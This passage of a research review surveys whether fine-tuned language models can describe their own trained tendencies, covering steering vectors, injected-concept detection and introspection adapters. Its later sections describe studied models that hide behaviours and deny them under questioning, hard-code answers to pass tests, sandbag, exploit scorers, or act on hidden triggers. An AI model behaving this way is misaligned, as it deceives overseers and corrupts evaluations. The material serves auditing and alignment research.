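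The vector worked at roughly the same layers for all four sets, and removing "you" from the questions made little difference. The researchers saw this as evidence against a separate awareness mechanism. A commenter objected that "which is better, safety or risk?" is hardly different from "which do you prefer?", and that the vector might encode both the behavior and awareness of it. One of the researchers agreed that the evidence was inconclusive.

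The questions without "you" also raise a doubt about the self-descriptions. If the vector makes the model favor safety whenever the subject comes up, then its answer of "safety" to a question about its own preferences may be another case of that tendency rather than a description of itself.

### Signs that the concept was there before

If fine-tuning draws on a concept the model already has, researchers should be able to locate that concept before training begins. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, did this for emergent misalignment, the broad harmfulness that can follow training on narrow harmful data. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with the speaker described as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected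 the description of the speaker. These differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, including computer code.

After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout training, none of its answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the reckless-speaker directions to the original model, without harmful training, made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

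Adding the directions gives stronger evidence than removing them, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful behavior, so the training may simply have failed. The experiment covers only one model. It measures what the model does, so it supports only the part of the hypothesis about behavior and doesn't test whether the same directions make a model call itself reckless.

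Other researchers have found a constant change in many fine-tuned models, though it seems to depend on the training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed what the training was about. An AI agent given information about the differences and five exchanges with the models identified the broad subject or aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

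Minder and colleagues think this happens because all the training examples share one concept. If every example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by keeping the concept of baking active all the time. When they added one unrelated text for every ten training examples, the traces became much weaker, and with two unrelated texts per example they nearly disappeared. Those tests used models trained on false facts, but the 288 risk questions are just as uniform, so the constant caution vector may also be partly due to the narrow data. Mixing unrelated text into the risk training would show whether the self-descriptions fade before the choices do.

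A direction that drives behavior also does not always affect self-description. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, gave versions of Qwen3-14B hidden behaviors, such as answering in French after a rare string of characters. They argue that models tend to answer general questions about themselves with stock claims of being helpful and harmless. They trained an extra adapter that kept the direction for the hidden behavior active during such answers, and it elicited descriptions of all seven behaviors. A random direction did not work. Steering with the right direction, without training an adapter, also failed to elicit a description of the one behavior they tried.

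### Many vectors for one concept

In the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues found that training produced vectors very different from the obvious ones. If "City 12345" stands for London, the obvious vector is the one that turns the activations for "City 12345" into those for "London". Adding this calculated vector at early layers did make the model answer as if it knew the city. For the functions, a learned vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions. When the researchers repeated the training with different random starting numbers, they got vectors with little similarity to one another.

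In the risk task, the directly trained vector and the one averaged from the adapter had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The tokens nearest to the directly trained vector were also harder to interpret.

Venkatesh and Kurapath give a mathematical reason to expect such differences. For small pushes, the change in a model's output is approximately *sJv*, where *J* is a table showing how sensitive the output is to each activation. If the output is insensitive to some direction *v*<sub>0</sub>, then *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = 0, and

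*J*(*v* + *v*<sub>0</sub>) = *Jv* + *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = *Jv*

so adding *v*<sub>0</sub> gives a different vector with the same effect. In experiments on five traits in two models, they found that two standard methods of extracting a vector gave similarities between −0.54 and 0.32 but nearly the same behavior. Two vectors that hardly affect the model would also pass this test, so the mathematical argument is more persuasive than the experiment.

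Training therefore finds one of many changes that lead the later layers to treat the code name as London, not necessarily the model's concept of London.

Wang and colleagues found that, on the city and function tasks, only models with a single-layer adapter could describe what they had learned. Models with adapters in every layer almost completely failed to do so. The researchers suspect that these larger adapters overfitted, meaning they fitted the training examples too closely to help with other questions. If so, learning a concept the model can describe is one of several ways to fit the training examples, and training may find another when it can change more layers. On the city task, even a single-layer adapter worked only around layers 14 to 16.

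This also limits what we can conclude from the constant vectors, because Wang and colleagues measured them in single-layer adapters. In Treutlein's experiments, GPT-3.5 learned to name cities through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and nobody outside the company can check whether that training added a constant vector.

### Separate directions for risk and code

Bozoukov and colleagues tested whether the explanation extends beyond risk. They trained rank-1 adapters in a single layer, extracted the main direction of change from each, and separately trained a steering vector for each task. The scores are again the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

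| Task | Rank-1 adapter | Vector extracted from the adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Word game, "ring" | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Word game, "spring" | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The single vectors did about as well as the adapters, apart from a modest drop for the extracted code vector. A rank-1 adapter can add only one direction, but the amount it adds depends on the text. With the extracted vectors, which add a fixed amount, the models could describe themselves almost as well. Bozoukov and colleagues attribute the small adapters' disadvantage in the word game to the game's greater complexity. They report results from the best layer for each task, which slightly overstates how well these adapters perform.

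They then trained two copies of the same coding model, one on risky choices and the other on insecure code, and compared the directions. When they obtained both directions by the same method, the cosine similarities were 0.02, 0.00 and −0.01. Across different methods, they ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. After any overlap with the code directions was removed, the risk vectors scored between 0.92 and 1.00. This test was very unlikely to fail, because even at a similarity of −0.27, removing the overlap shortens a vector by less than 4%.

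Low similarity between vectors is weak evidence that they represent separate concepts, since repeated runs on a single function also produce dissimilar vectors. The researchers also tested a vector from one task on the other task's questions, and the low scores are better evidence that the vectors were largely specific to their tasks.

Training on similar tendencies can produce more overlap. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one, by how strongly each one pushed toward misaligned answers. The same three heads were in the top five in all three models.

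Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with the original model's outputs reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, and 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads had a much smaller effect. The test used only nine prompts and measured behavior, not self-description, but it suggests that the risk and code vectors differ because gambling and insecure code are different concepts in the model, and that training does not always create something new for each dataset.

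Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that their models adopt separate self-aware personas rather than having a unified awareness of themselves. Their results count against the idea that fine-tuning switches on one general ability to monitor behavior. If it did, a vector learned from risky choices should also have helped the model notice that its code was insecure.

But the model could have had a general self-monitoring ability before fine-tuning. Suppose it could already report whichever concept was most active. Training on gambles would then only have to activate "risk", and training on bad code would only have to activate "insecure". The two vectors would be unrelated, and neither would help with the other task, as Bozoukov and colleagues found. Their experiments show that fine-tuning can produce accurate self-descriptions without adding a self-monitoring ability, but they don't show whether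 the model already had one.

### A trigger the model could not report

A constant steering vector can make a model behave differently when a trigger is present. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to play safe otherwise. Both an adapter and a single steering vector worked almost perfectly on new questions, even though the researchers added the same vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was there.

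The vector may have this effect through attention. An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with earlier tokens, and the matches determine which of them it draws on. The vector could change the query so that it matches the trigger if present and nothing otherwise. When the researchers replaced the last token's queries with the original model's in all the layers they tested, the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

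However, Gemma could not report that it had a trigger. The *Interim Research Report* describes ten questions about this, each asked with the answers in both orders. The original model and a control model, for which the trigger had no connection with risk, both claimed to have a trigger more often than the models that had one. This conflicts with Betley's finding that models can sometimes tell whether they have a trigger. The researchers thought that Gemma might be too small, or that the earlier success had been luck.

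A commenter suggested another reason. Having a hidden trigger sounds unsafe, so training a model to be safe when the trigger is absent may also have trained it to deny having one. The researchers had already run a version that didn't change the model's ordinary behavior when the trigger was absent. In that version, the original model claimed to have a trigger just as often as the trained models did. But the trained models had also learned the behavior much less well, so this test is weaker than the first.

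### Rules that depend on earlier letters

This account would probably fit an artificial grammar badly, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. In the grammar that Dienes and Perruchet used, R may follow the V in MTTVR, but only X may follow a V that opens a string. A constant addition that favored R would be right in the first case and wrong in the second. To follow the grammar, a model would need different additions at different points in the string, or attention heads that already track the relevant letters.

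Fine-tuning could probably provide one or the other. An adapter of high enough rank can add different vectors at different points, and the trigger experiment shows that even a constant vector can make behavior depend on earlier text. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) finds that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions, so fine-tuning might still teach a rule that no steering vector captures.

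The grammar is likely to be harder for a model to describe than to follow, because the model would have no existing concept of a new grammar for training to strengthen. In contrast, a vector attached to a made-up function name can be enough for a model to state 3*x* + 2, presumably because the model already knows how to multiply by 3 and add 2, and how to write that down. Position alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since "ends with *sharp*" is also a rule about position and takes only three words to state.

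## Does the description depend on the behavior it describes?

A model trained on gambles may have learned to gamble and, separately, to call itself a gambler. Its description would then be correct without depending on how it chooses.

### The argument from causal bypassing

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who had worked together on the experiment with 100 characters, named this problem causal bypassing in November 2025. Their argument has four steps:

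1. An introspective report has to depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Someone who has read that people judge risks by whatever comes easily to mind can say, correctly, that she does this too, without ever having noticed herself doing it.
2. To test for dependence, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. They may fine-tune the model, add a vector to its activations or put a hint in its prompt.
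3. Any of these interventions may also change the report directly, by a route that does not pass through the state.
4. A report that changes along with the state may therefore not depend on it.

Suppose fine-tuning on gambles made a model risk-seeking, and the model later lost that preference but was otherwise unchanged. It would stop calling itself risk-seeking if its description depended on its preferences, but not if it had only stored a sentence such as "I am risk-seeking". Betley's team had already acknowledged that their results fit either explanation.

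A third possibility is that the model's choices and its description both depend on the shared concept from the previous section. Weakening that concept should then change both. But if a new rule stopped the model from gambling without changing the concept, the description would no longer match the choices.

The difference matters most in situations unlike the training data. A model trained on bets about money may not gamble with a patient's treatment. If it were relying on a stored sentence, it would still describe itself as risk-taking there, because training cannot supply a correct sentence for every situation. A description that depended on the model's actual preferences would be more likely to be right.

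Descriptions and behavior can change separately. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) tested steering vectors in 40 combinations of method, model and task. Vectors for a risk-taking disposition or a personality profile changed what models said about themselves in 31 combinations, but changed their behavior in none. Vectors derived from a model's own choices changed its behavior but only weakly affected its self-reports. But Wang and colleagues' caution vector affected both, so the result depends on how researchers obtain the vector.

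A correlation between report and behavior can also mislead. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), asking a model about a trait may influence its later behavior in the same session. In separate sessions, and after accounting for each model's general response style, the correlation held at scale on only two measures, and mainly in a few models. On one measure, a test of stereotyped associations, the correlation was negative. The paper attributes this relationship to a common origin in training.

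### Models that predict their own answers

Researchers can also look for dependence by testing for privileged access, as Song and colleagues did with grammar. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection by such access. Under this definition, a model introspects a fact if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not.

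They asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its output would be if the prompt were "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would continue with "Fuji" should say "u". They also asked whether a number the model gave would be even, or whether its choice would favor wealth. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

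GPT-4o got 32.6% of these questions right, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, and its accuracy on new kinds of task rose to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, trained on the same facts about GPT-4o, predicted GPT-4o's behavior with only 36.6% accuracy. Llama also predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did, with 48.5% accuracy compared with 31.8%. Extra data did not close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

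The models also learned to predict the probabilities of their answers more accurately, although their training examples showed only the most likely answer. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should give "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. Training Llama on its own behavior cut the average gap between its predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while training one model on the other's behavior left the gap at 21.3.

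Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions included. On prompts where its behavior had changed, the model predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%.

The researchers consider a deflationary explanation likely. The model may run the task internally, arrive at "Fuji", and read off the second letter. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on these experiments, compares this to asking someone whether she would say that Lincoln was the 14th president, which she can answer just by thinking about Lincoln. On this explanation, Llama would predict its own answers better than GPT-4o can because GPT-4o cannot run the task the way Llama does.

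This explanation weakens the claim that the model examines itself, but it also answers the worry about bypassing. If a model predicts its behavior by running the task, the prediction depends on the machinery that produces the behavior and should change when that machinery does. But a model can silently run only short tasks. The trained models could not reliably predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect biases in their own answers.

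A general tendency is even harder to describe, because no single answer establishes it. A model could in principle simulate its choice in a typical lottery and report the result, but training on single answers doesn't seem to help with tendencies. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models from four families to predict their answers to individual prompts, the models got better at those predictions, but their knowledge of their own dispositions did not improve.

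The reports of risk-taking also fail Binder's test for a simpler reason. The training examples visibly favor gambles, so a second model given the same data could name the tendency too. The reports may still depend on the model's preferences, but their accuracy is not evidence of privileged access.

### Detecting an injected concept

A cleaner test would change a model's internal state without giving the model another way to reach the right answer. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic attempted this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made a steering vector for a word by comparing the model's activations on "Tell me about [word]" with its activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

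Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently said yes, named the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models he tested claimed to detect one. He also injected the vectors before unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers.

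In a successful answer, reporting the injection is more informative than naming the concept. A vector for bread makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so naming the concept may be bypassing. But bread is unrelated to tampering, and Morris and Plunkett argued that it was hard to see how the vector could lead a model to report an injection unless the report passed through the altered state. They initially considered this the only experiment that effectively ruled out bypassing, then added a note that even the report of an injection might not rule it out.

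*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* explains how a model's report might not depend on what it describes. A person who says "ouch" when pinched has expressed pain without reflecting on it. Similarly, the vector may incline the model to talk about bread, and claiming to have detected an injected thought is a natural way to bring bread up. Lindsey replied in correspondence that an alternative prompt, which let the model discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, made little difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Uzay Macar and colleagues, supports him. They tried a similar prompt and another that penalized any mention of a concept. Two open models still detected some injections and never reported one that had not happened.

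*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of the coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. They named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" 74.8% of the time, whichever concept had been injected. The models could evidently detect that something was unusual but usually could not identify it.

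However, their controls weaken even the first half of that conclusion. At many layers, the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that they had. At one of the better settings, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent trials. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so part of the effect remains.

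The ability may also be stronger than ordinary answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied noticing anything, although its middle layers contained clear signs of detection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its reported detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

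### A detector for unusual activity

Macar and colleagues traced how one model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injections. They found that components they call gates push the model toward answering "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates many other components in earlier layers, each sensitive to different disturbances, and together these make the gates less active.

When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they began the model's answer for it, the model still named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Detecting and naming therefore rely on largely different mechanisms, which agrees with the "apple" result.

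Detection also involves more than a tendency to say yes. If a vector triggered detection only because it resembled the direction for "yes", the opposite vector should not trigger it. But for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, steering from the first concept toward the second and steering in the opposite direction both triggered detection.

In OLMo, whose developers published its successive versions, the ability appeared only after training on preferences between better and worse answers. The version given only ordinary fine-tuning on examples claimed injections more often when there were none. The experiments on risk and insecure code also used ordinary fine-tuning on examples, but mostly on chat models that had probably already received preference training. The OLMo result makes it unlikely that fine-tuning on gambles created a detector in those models, but they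 may already have had one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models detect irregularity in general. They added a condition in which the prompt told a model that it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, which could detect injections, often reported one here too. Their only other option was to answer that nothing had happened, so the mistake is understandable. But when the researchers added a third option, "the text was manipulated", the models still could not reliably distinguish odd prompts from altered activations. Llama performed near chance, and Gemma usually answered that nothing had happened.

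Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activations. When they broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell close to that of always choosing the most common label. With the original labels, simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models. So an accurate report about an internal state may come entirely from the text that produced the state.

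Neither result shows that detection is independent of the model's internal state. A general alarm still has to respond to something inside the model, but the models cannot reliably tell what set it off. Singh's team could not test Claude, and stronger models may do better.

Even a perfect ability to detect injected concepts might not help a model describe a trained tendency, because a habit learned in fine-tuning is normal for the model, while an injected concept is out of place. If training keeps the concept of caution active all the time, as it did in Gemma, the model may have nothing unusual to detect.

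### Explanations that follow a changing model

One experiment partly resembles the imagined case of the model that stops being risk-seeking. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (June 2026) trained models to explain their answers, let the answers change, and checked whether the explanations changed too.

Their main model was Qwen3-8B. In one task it answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". It then had to say whether it would change its answer if the hint were removed, and to what. The researchers obtained the correct explanations by giving the original model each question with and without the hint. These explanations stayed the same throughout training, which minimized

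loss = explanation error + λ × distance from the original behavior

The second term made the model less likely to change its answers, but it still changed some. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model chooses B with or without the hint. The trained model has learned from its training data to say that the hint changes its answer, which is no longer true.

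Where the old and new explanations differed, the model gave the one that fitted its current behavior 79% of the time. The figure was 82% in a task about judging people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% in one about refusing requests. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the second term in the formula, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

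The researchers also tested behavior that the model could only have acquired in training. They taught it to answer ordinary questions and explain its answers, but taught it only the answers to a set of nonsense questions. It then correctly explained its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. A model that hadn't been trained on the nonsense questions predicted those explanations only at chance.

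To test whether answers and explanations share internal computations, the researchers copied activations from one question to another. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. In the model trained without the second term, the correlation was 0.527.

This is good evidence against a stored description, because the stored description would have been wrong. It is weaker evidence of self-examination, since the model may be answering the question without the hint and comparing the answers. The conditions for coupling are also unclear. When the researchers deliberately made some training explanations wrong, coupling appeared only if at least 70% of the explanations matched the model's current behavior. Yet coupling also appeared when they used Llama's explanations, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Random errors may disrupt coupling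 more than another model's consistent errors do.

Guo's models had practice in explaining themselves, and each learned to explain the effect of one kind of cue. Betley's models had to describe a tendency across many situations without such practice. The closest thing to this test for them is the corrective training described earlier, after which self-ratings no longer matched behavior in some of the smaller models.

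### Looking for a shared cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (October 2026), David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau returned to the characters with random preferences and looked inside Qwen3-32B for a common source of its choices and reports. They trained the model only on choices and tested it at two points.

| Stage of training | Correlation of its choices with the intended preferences | Correlation of its reports with its choices |
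|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 steps | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had mostly learned to choose correctly long before it could report its preferences. A model can evidently have a preference it cannot yet describe, and learn to describe it accurately through more practice in choosing.

The researchers suspect that this happens when the preferences move to earlier layers, where the parts of the model that put things into words can use them. When they removed the added weights layer by layer, the later version lost its preferences five or six layers sooner than the earlier one. Qwen3-14B reported poorly when they trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

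Next, they trained small adapters on top of each version, one for each new character. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both chose well but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others. In the first group, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the second, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

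A direct intervention gave a similar result. The researchers switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of the effect.

If these models had stored their preferences separately for choosing and for reporting, the two tasks should have relied on different parts of the model. But the similarity scores overlap between groups of models, so they distinguish groups better than individual models. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that reports accurately but has a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports do not come from the process they describe.

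A shared source rules out bypassing if the report describes a stored preference that drives both tasks, because the report then depends on what it describes. If the report instead describes how the model actually chooses, the dependence is only indirect. Something could change the choices after the shared layers without changing the report, which would then be wrong.

### What would count as introspection

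Sceptics and their opponents often agree about the results but disagree about what counts as introspection. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the state it describes. Song and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, because a model can meet that standard by reading clues in its own text. The table compares five definitions. The entries in the last column are inferred by applying each definition to a model that predicts its answer by silently running the task.

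| Definition | What it requires of a report | Does silently running the task qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Comsa and Shanahan | Accuracy and a causal link to the state | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | A stronger model with the same training data could not give it | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | It is more reliable than any equally cheap method open to an outsider | Probably not, if the outsider can run the model |
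| Lindsey | It is accurate, depends on the state, does not rely on reading earlier output, and comes from an internal representation of the state | Only if the model represents the answer as its own |
| Singh and colleagues | It comes from a separate process that monitors the first | No |

Singh and colleagues trace their standard to philosophers such as David Armstrong, who regarded introspection as a kind of inner sense. They point out that everything a language model does involves its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody calls this introspection. Privileged access is therefore necessary but not enough. In their view, researchers also have to find a second process inside the model that is directed at the first, and behavior alone cannot establish that.

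Other philosophers require less for self-knowledge. Peter Carruthers argues that people learn about their own attitudes by the same kind of inference they use to learn about other people's. Alex Byrne holds that people can answer many questions about their minds by looking at the world, as in the Lincoln example. If either is right about people, a model that runs the task and reads off the answer comes closer to ordinary self-knowledge than the sceptics allow.

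*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives another reason to doubt that reports of risk-taking are introspective on any demanding definition. A model writing dialogue for Spider-Man can use one description of the character to have him praise justice in one scene and reject a villain's offer in another. A model trained on gambles may be playing a risk-taking assistant in the same way, much as Weckauff and colleagues suggested for harmful models. The essay still considers introspection a feasible goal for deliberate training.

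Macar's work partly meets the sceptics' demand for evidence from inside the model. It finds a circuit that detects disturbances and is largely separate from the one that names them. Singh and colleagues reply that the circuit may only detect anomalies. But for anyone who wants to rely on a model's reports, a second process matters less than whether the reports change when the behavior does.

### What "the model knows its tendency" can mean

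In the weakest sense, a model knows its tendency if it can describe it correctly. Many fine-tuned models meet this standard for simple tendencies.

A stronger reading is that the description and the behavior use the same stored information. The caution vector and Atkinson's accurate reporters support this for risk and for the characters' preferences, but only in particular models and training conditions. The evidence doesn't support a stronger reading for a tendency that a model learned from examples alone.

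Some models also know what they would do, in the sense that they can work out a specific answer before giving it. Binder's and Guo's results support this for short answers from models trained in self-prediction or explanation. This ability doesn't extend to knowing what they are like in general.

The evidence does not show that a model learns about its tendency by monitoring its own choices, or that its description would change if the tendency disappeared. To test this, researchers would have to suppress a model's risk-taking without changing its concept of risk or training it on new descriptions, then ask it again whether it takes risks.

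## Where models' self-descriptions fail

The models that described themselves well had mostly learned one of a few tendencies, such as taking risks, and researchers asked them about it directly. A question about choosing between lotteries already indicates that the behavior involves risk. In 2026, researchers tested whether models could describe hundreds of other trained behaviors when asked vaguer questions, and then whether they could describe ordinary behavior that nobody had deliberately trained. Models did much worse on both.

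### Hundreds of trained behaviors

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a language model to have one main behavior each. One copy brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, another always picks the cheapest home, and a third plays down fire risks. Some behaviors appear only under a certain condition. For example, one copy adds mistakes when asked to fix spelling. To create each behavior, the researchers instructed a model to act that way, kept the responses that complied, and used them as training data.

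They then asked the copies general questions, such as "Are there any unusual characteristics you display only for certain types of prompts?" Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all described their trained behavior correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger two did no better than the smallest.

A better explanation for the low scores than strict marking is that some copies rarely or never showed the behavior they were trained on, so they had little to report. The marking was lenient enough that a model that wrote overlong responses would get credit for saying that it had "issues with response length".

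The researchers next trained an introspection adapter, a low-rank adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the same setup, writes the weights of fine-tuned copy *i* as

θ<sub>*i*</sub> = θ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>*i*</sub>

where θ<sub>0</sub> is the original model and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is everything fine-tuning changed. The adapter *A* has to make the copy answer questions about its own τ<sub>*i*</sub>. Shenoy's team attached the same adapter to one copy after another, asked a question, and adjusted *A* to minimize

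loss = −log *P*(correct description | question, θ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>*i*</sub> + *A*)

averaged over copies and questions. They kept θ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>*i*</sub> fixed throughout. Copies with very different behaviors get similar questions, so the adapter cannot succeed by learning one good answer. It has to draw on whatever differs between the copies.

The researchers gave their main adapters a second round of training, using copies they had held back from the first. They collected several descriptions from each copy, had another model grade them, and trained the adapters to prefer the accurate ones. This made invented behaviors less common in the descriptions.

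Even without the second round, the adapter raised the rate of correct descriptions to 37.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model and 77.3% in the largest, for behaviors it had not been trained to describe. Size therefore helped only the models with an adapter.

Much smaller additions also partly worked. Adding one fixed vector at a single layer of the 14-billion-weight model made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common. A rank-1 adapter at a single layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's score. One vector cannot hold descriptions of hundreds of behaviors, so their content must come from the fine-tuned models.

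Shenoy and colleagues also looked for that content inside a copy that adds a safety warning and a list of protective gear to every sentence. When the copy answered questions about itself, words related to this habit appeared in its middle layers but faded before the last ones. With a small adapter added, the words lasted through the final layers. This is only one example, and the copy may have been preparing to add a warning to its answer, not to describe the habit.

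The wording of the question also matters. After training that included yes-or-no questions, Llama 3.3 70B correctly said whether it had a particular behavior more than 90% of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time if yes and no were equally common answers.

### Models trained to deny what they do

A harder test uses AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring one country's interests. Its creators also trained the models not to admit to these behaviors when questioned. With an introspection adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behavior correctly at least once.

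The researchers also gave the adapter to an AI agent that investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With the adapter, the agent guessed right at least once for 59% of the models on average, compared with 53% with the next best tool. The agent could also chat with the models normally, so the 59% doesn't reflect the adapter's effect alone.

Two models show the adapter's effect more clearly. One praises everything that Anthropic's researchers do, and the other hard-codes the expected answers into its programs so that they pass tests. Neither had ever admitted its behavior, even under adversarial questioning. With the adapter, they described their behavior correctly 22% and 26% of the time. Training them to deny the behavior had changed their answers without erasing the information about it.

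Whether the models knew about their behavior all along depends on what counts as knowing. The adapter was not trained on these behaviors, so the information must have come from the model's own weights, and the small adapter was enough to turn it into words. But the adapter may be interpreting the traces of fine-tuning, much as an outside analyst can from activations. Shenoy and colleagues think it draws out an ability the models already have, though they do not claim that the result is introspection in Binder's sense.

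The models' descriptions were often incomplete. One model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system, all serving a single hidden goal. It acknowledged 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without, but it never stated the goal. Nine other models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. Reports from seven of them showed that they had stopped refusing harmful requests, but none mentioned the code.

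The adapter also makes models describe behaviors they don't have, usually ones from its own training. Shenoy's team tried it on two models that deliberately do badly on tests. Some kind of deliberate underperformance was described in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without this behavior. The details were typically wrong. For instance, answers described needing a password to get certain questions right, which was true of models in the adapter's training but not of these two.

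### Behaviors hidden behind triggers

In July 2026 Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the published adapter for Qwen3-14B on seven hidden behaviors. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers described the behavior.

| When the behavior appears | What the model does | Hit rate with the earlier adapter |
|---|---|---|
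| The prompt contains a rare string of characters | Answers entirely in French | 0.00 |
| The prompt contains some French | Mixes French phrases into an English answer | 1.00 |
| The prompt contains a personal aside in parentheses | Formats its answer as a computer terminal session | 1.00 |
| The user asks for a word count | Phrases its answer as a request for cooperation | Near 0 |
| Certain general instructions precede a question | Gives false or absurd answers, after training on wrong trivia answers | 0.08 |
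| The prompt mentions fish or the sea | Gives dangerous advice, after training on poisoned fish recipes | 0.37 |
| Various prompts | Brings up German nationalism or Nazi-era history, after training to name former German cities | 0.33 |

The two perfect scores may not show that the adapter works on new behaviors. Kutsyk and Zieliński reconstructed its creators' probable data split, and both behaviors fell in the part used to train the adapter. Its success also depended on how the researchers had fine-tuned the model. Its hit rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when they used a larger fine-tuning adapter to teach the model to insert French phrases.

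When the earlier adapter failed, the models usually described some other behavior with confidence. For two of the behaviors, answering in French and asking for cooperation, at least 99% of answers described a distinctive habit the model did not have. Across all seven behaviors and a control model with no hidden behavior, 59% of answers were false reports of this kind. An auditor who relied on them would waste time looking for the wrong problem.

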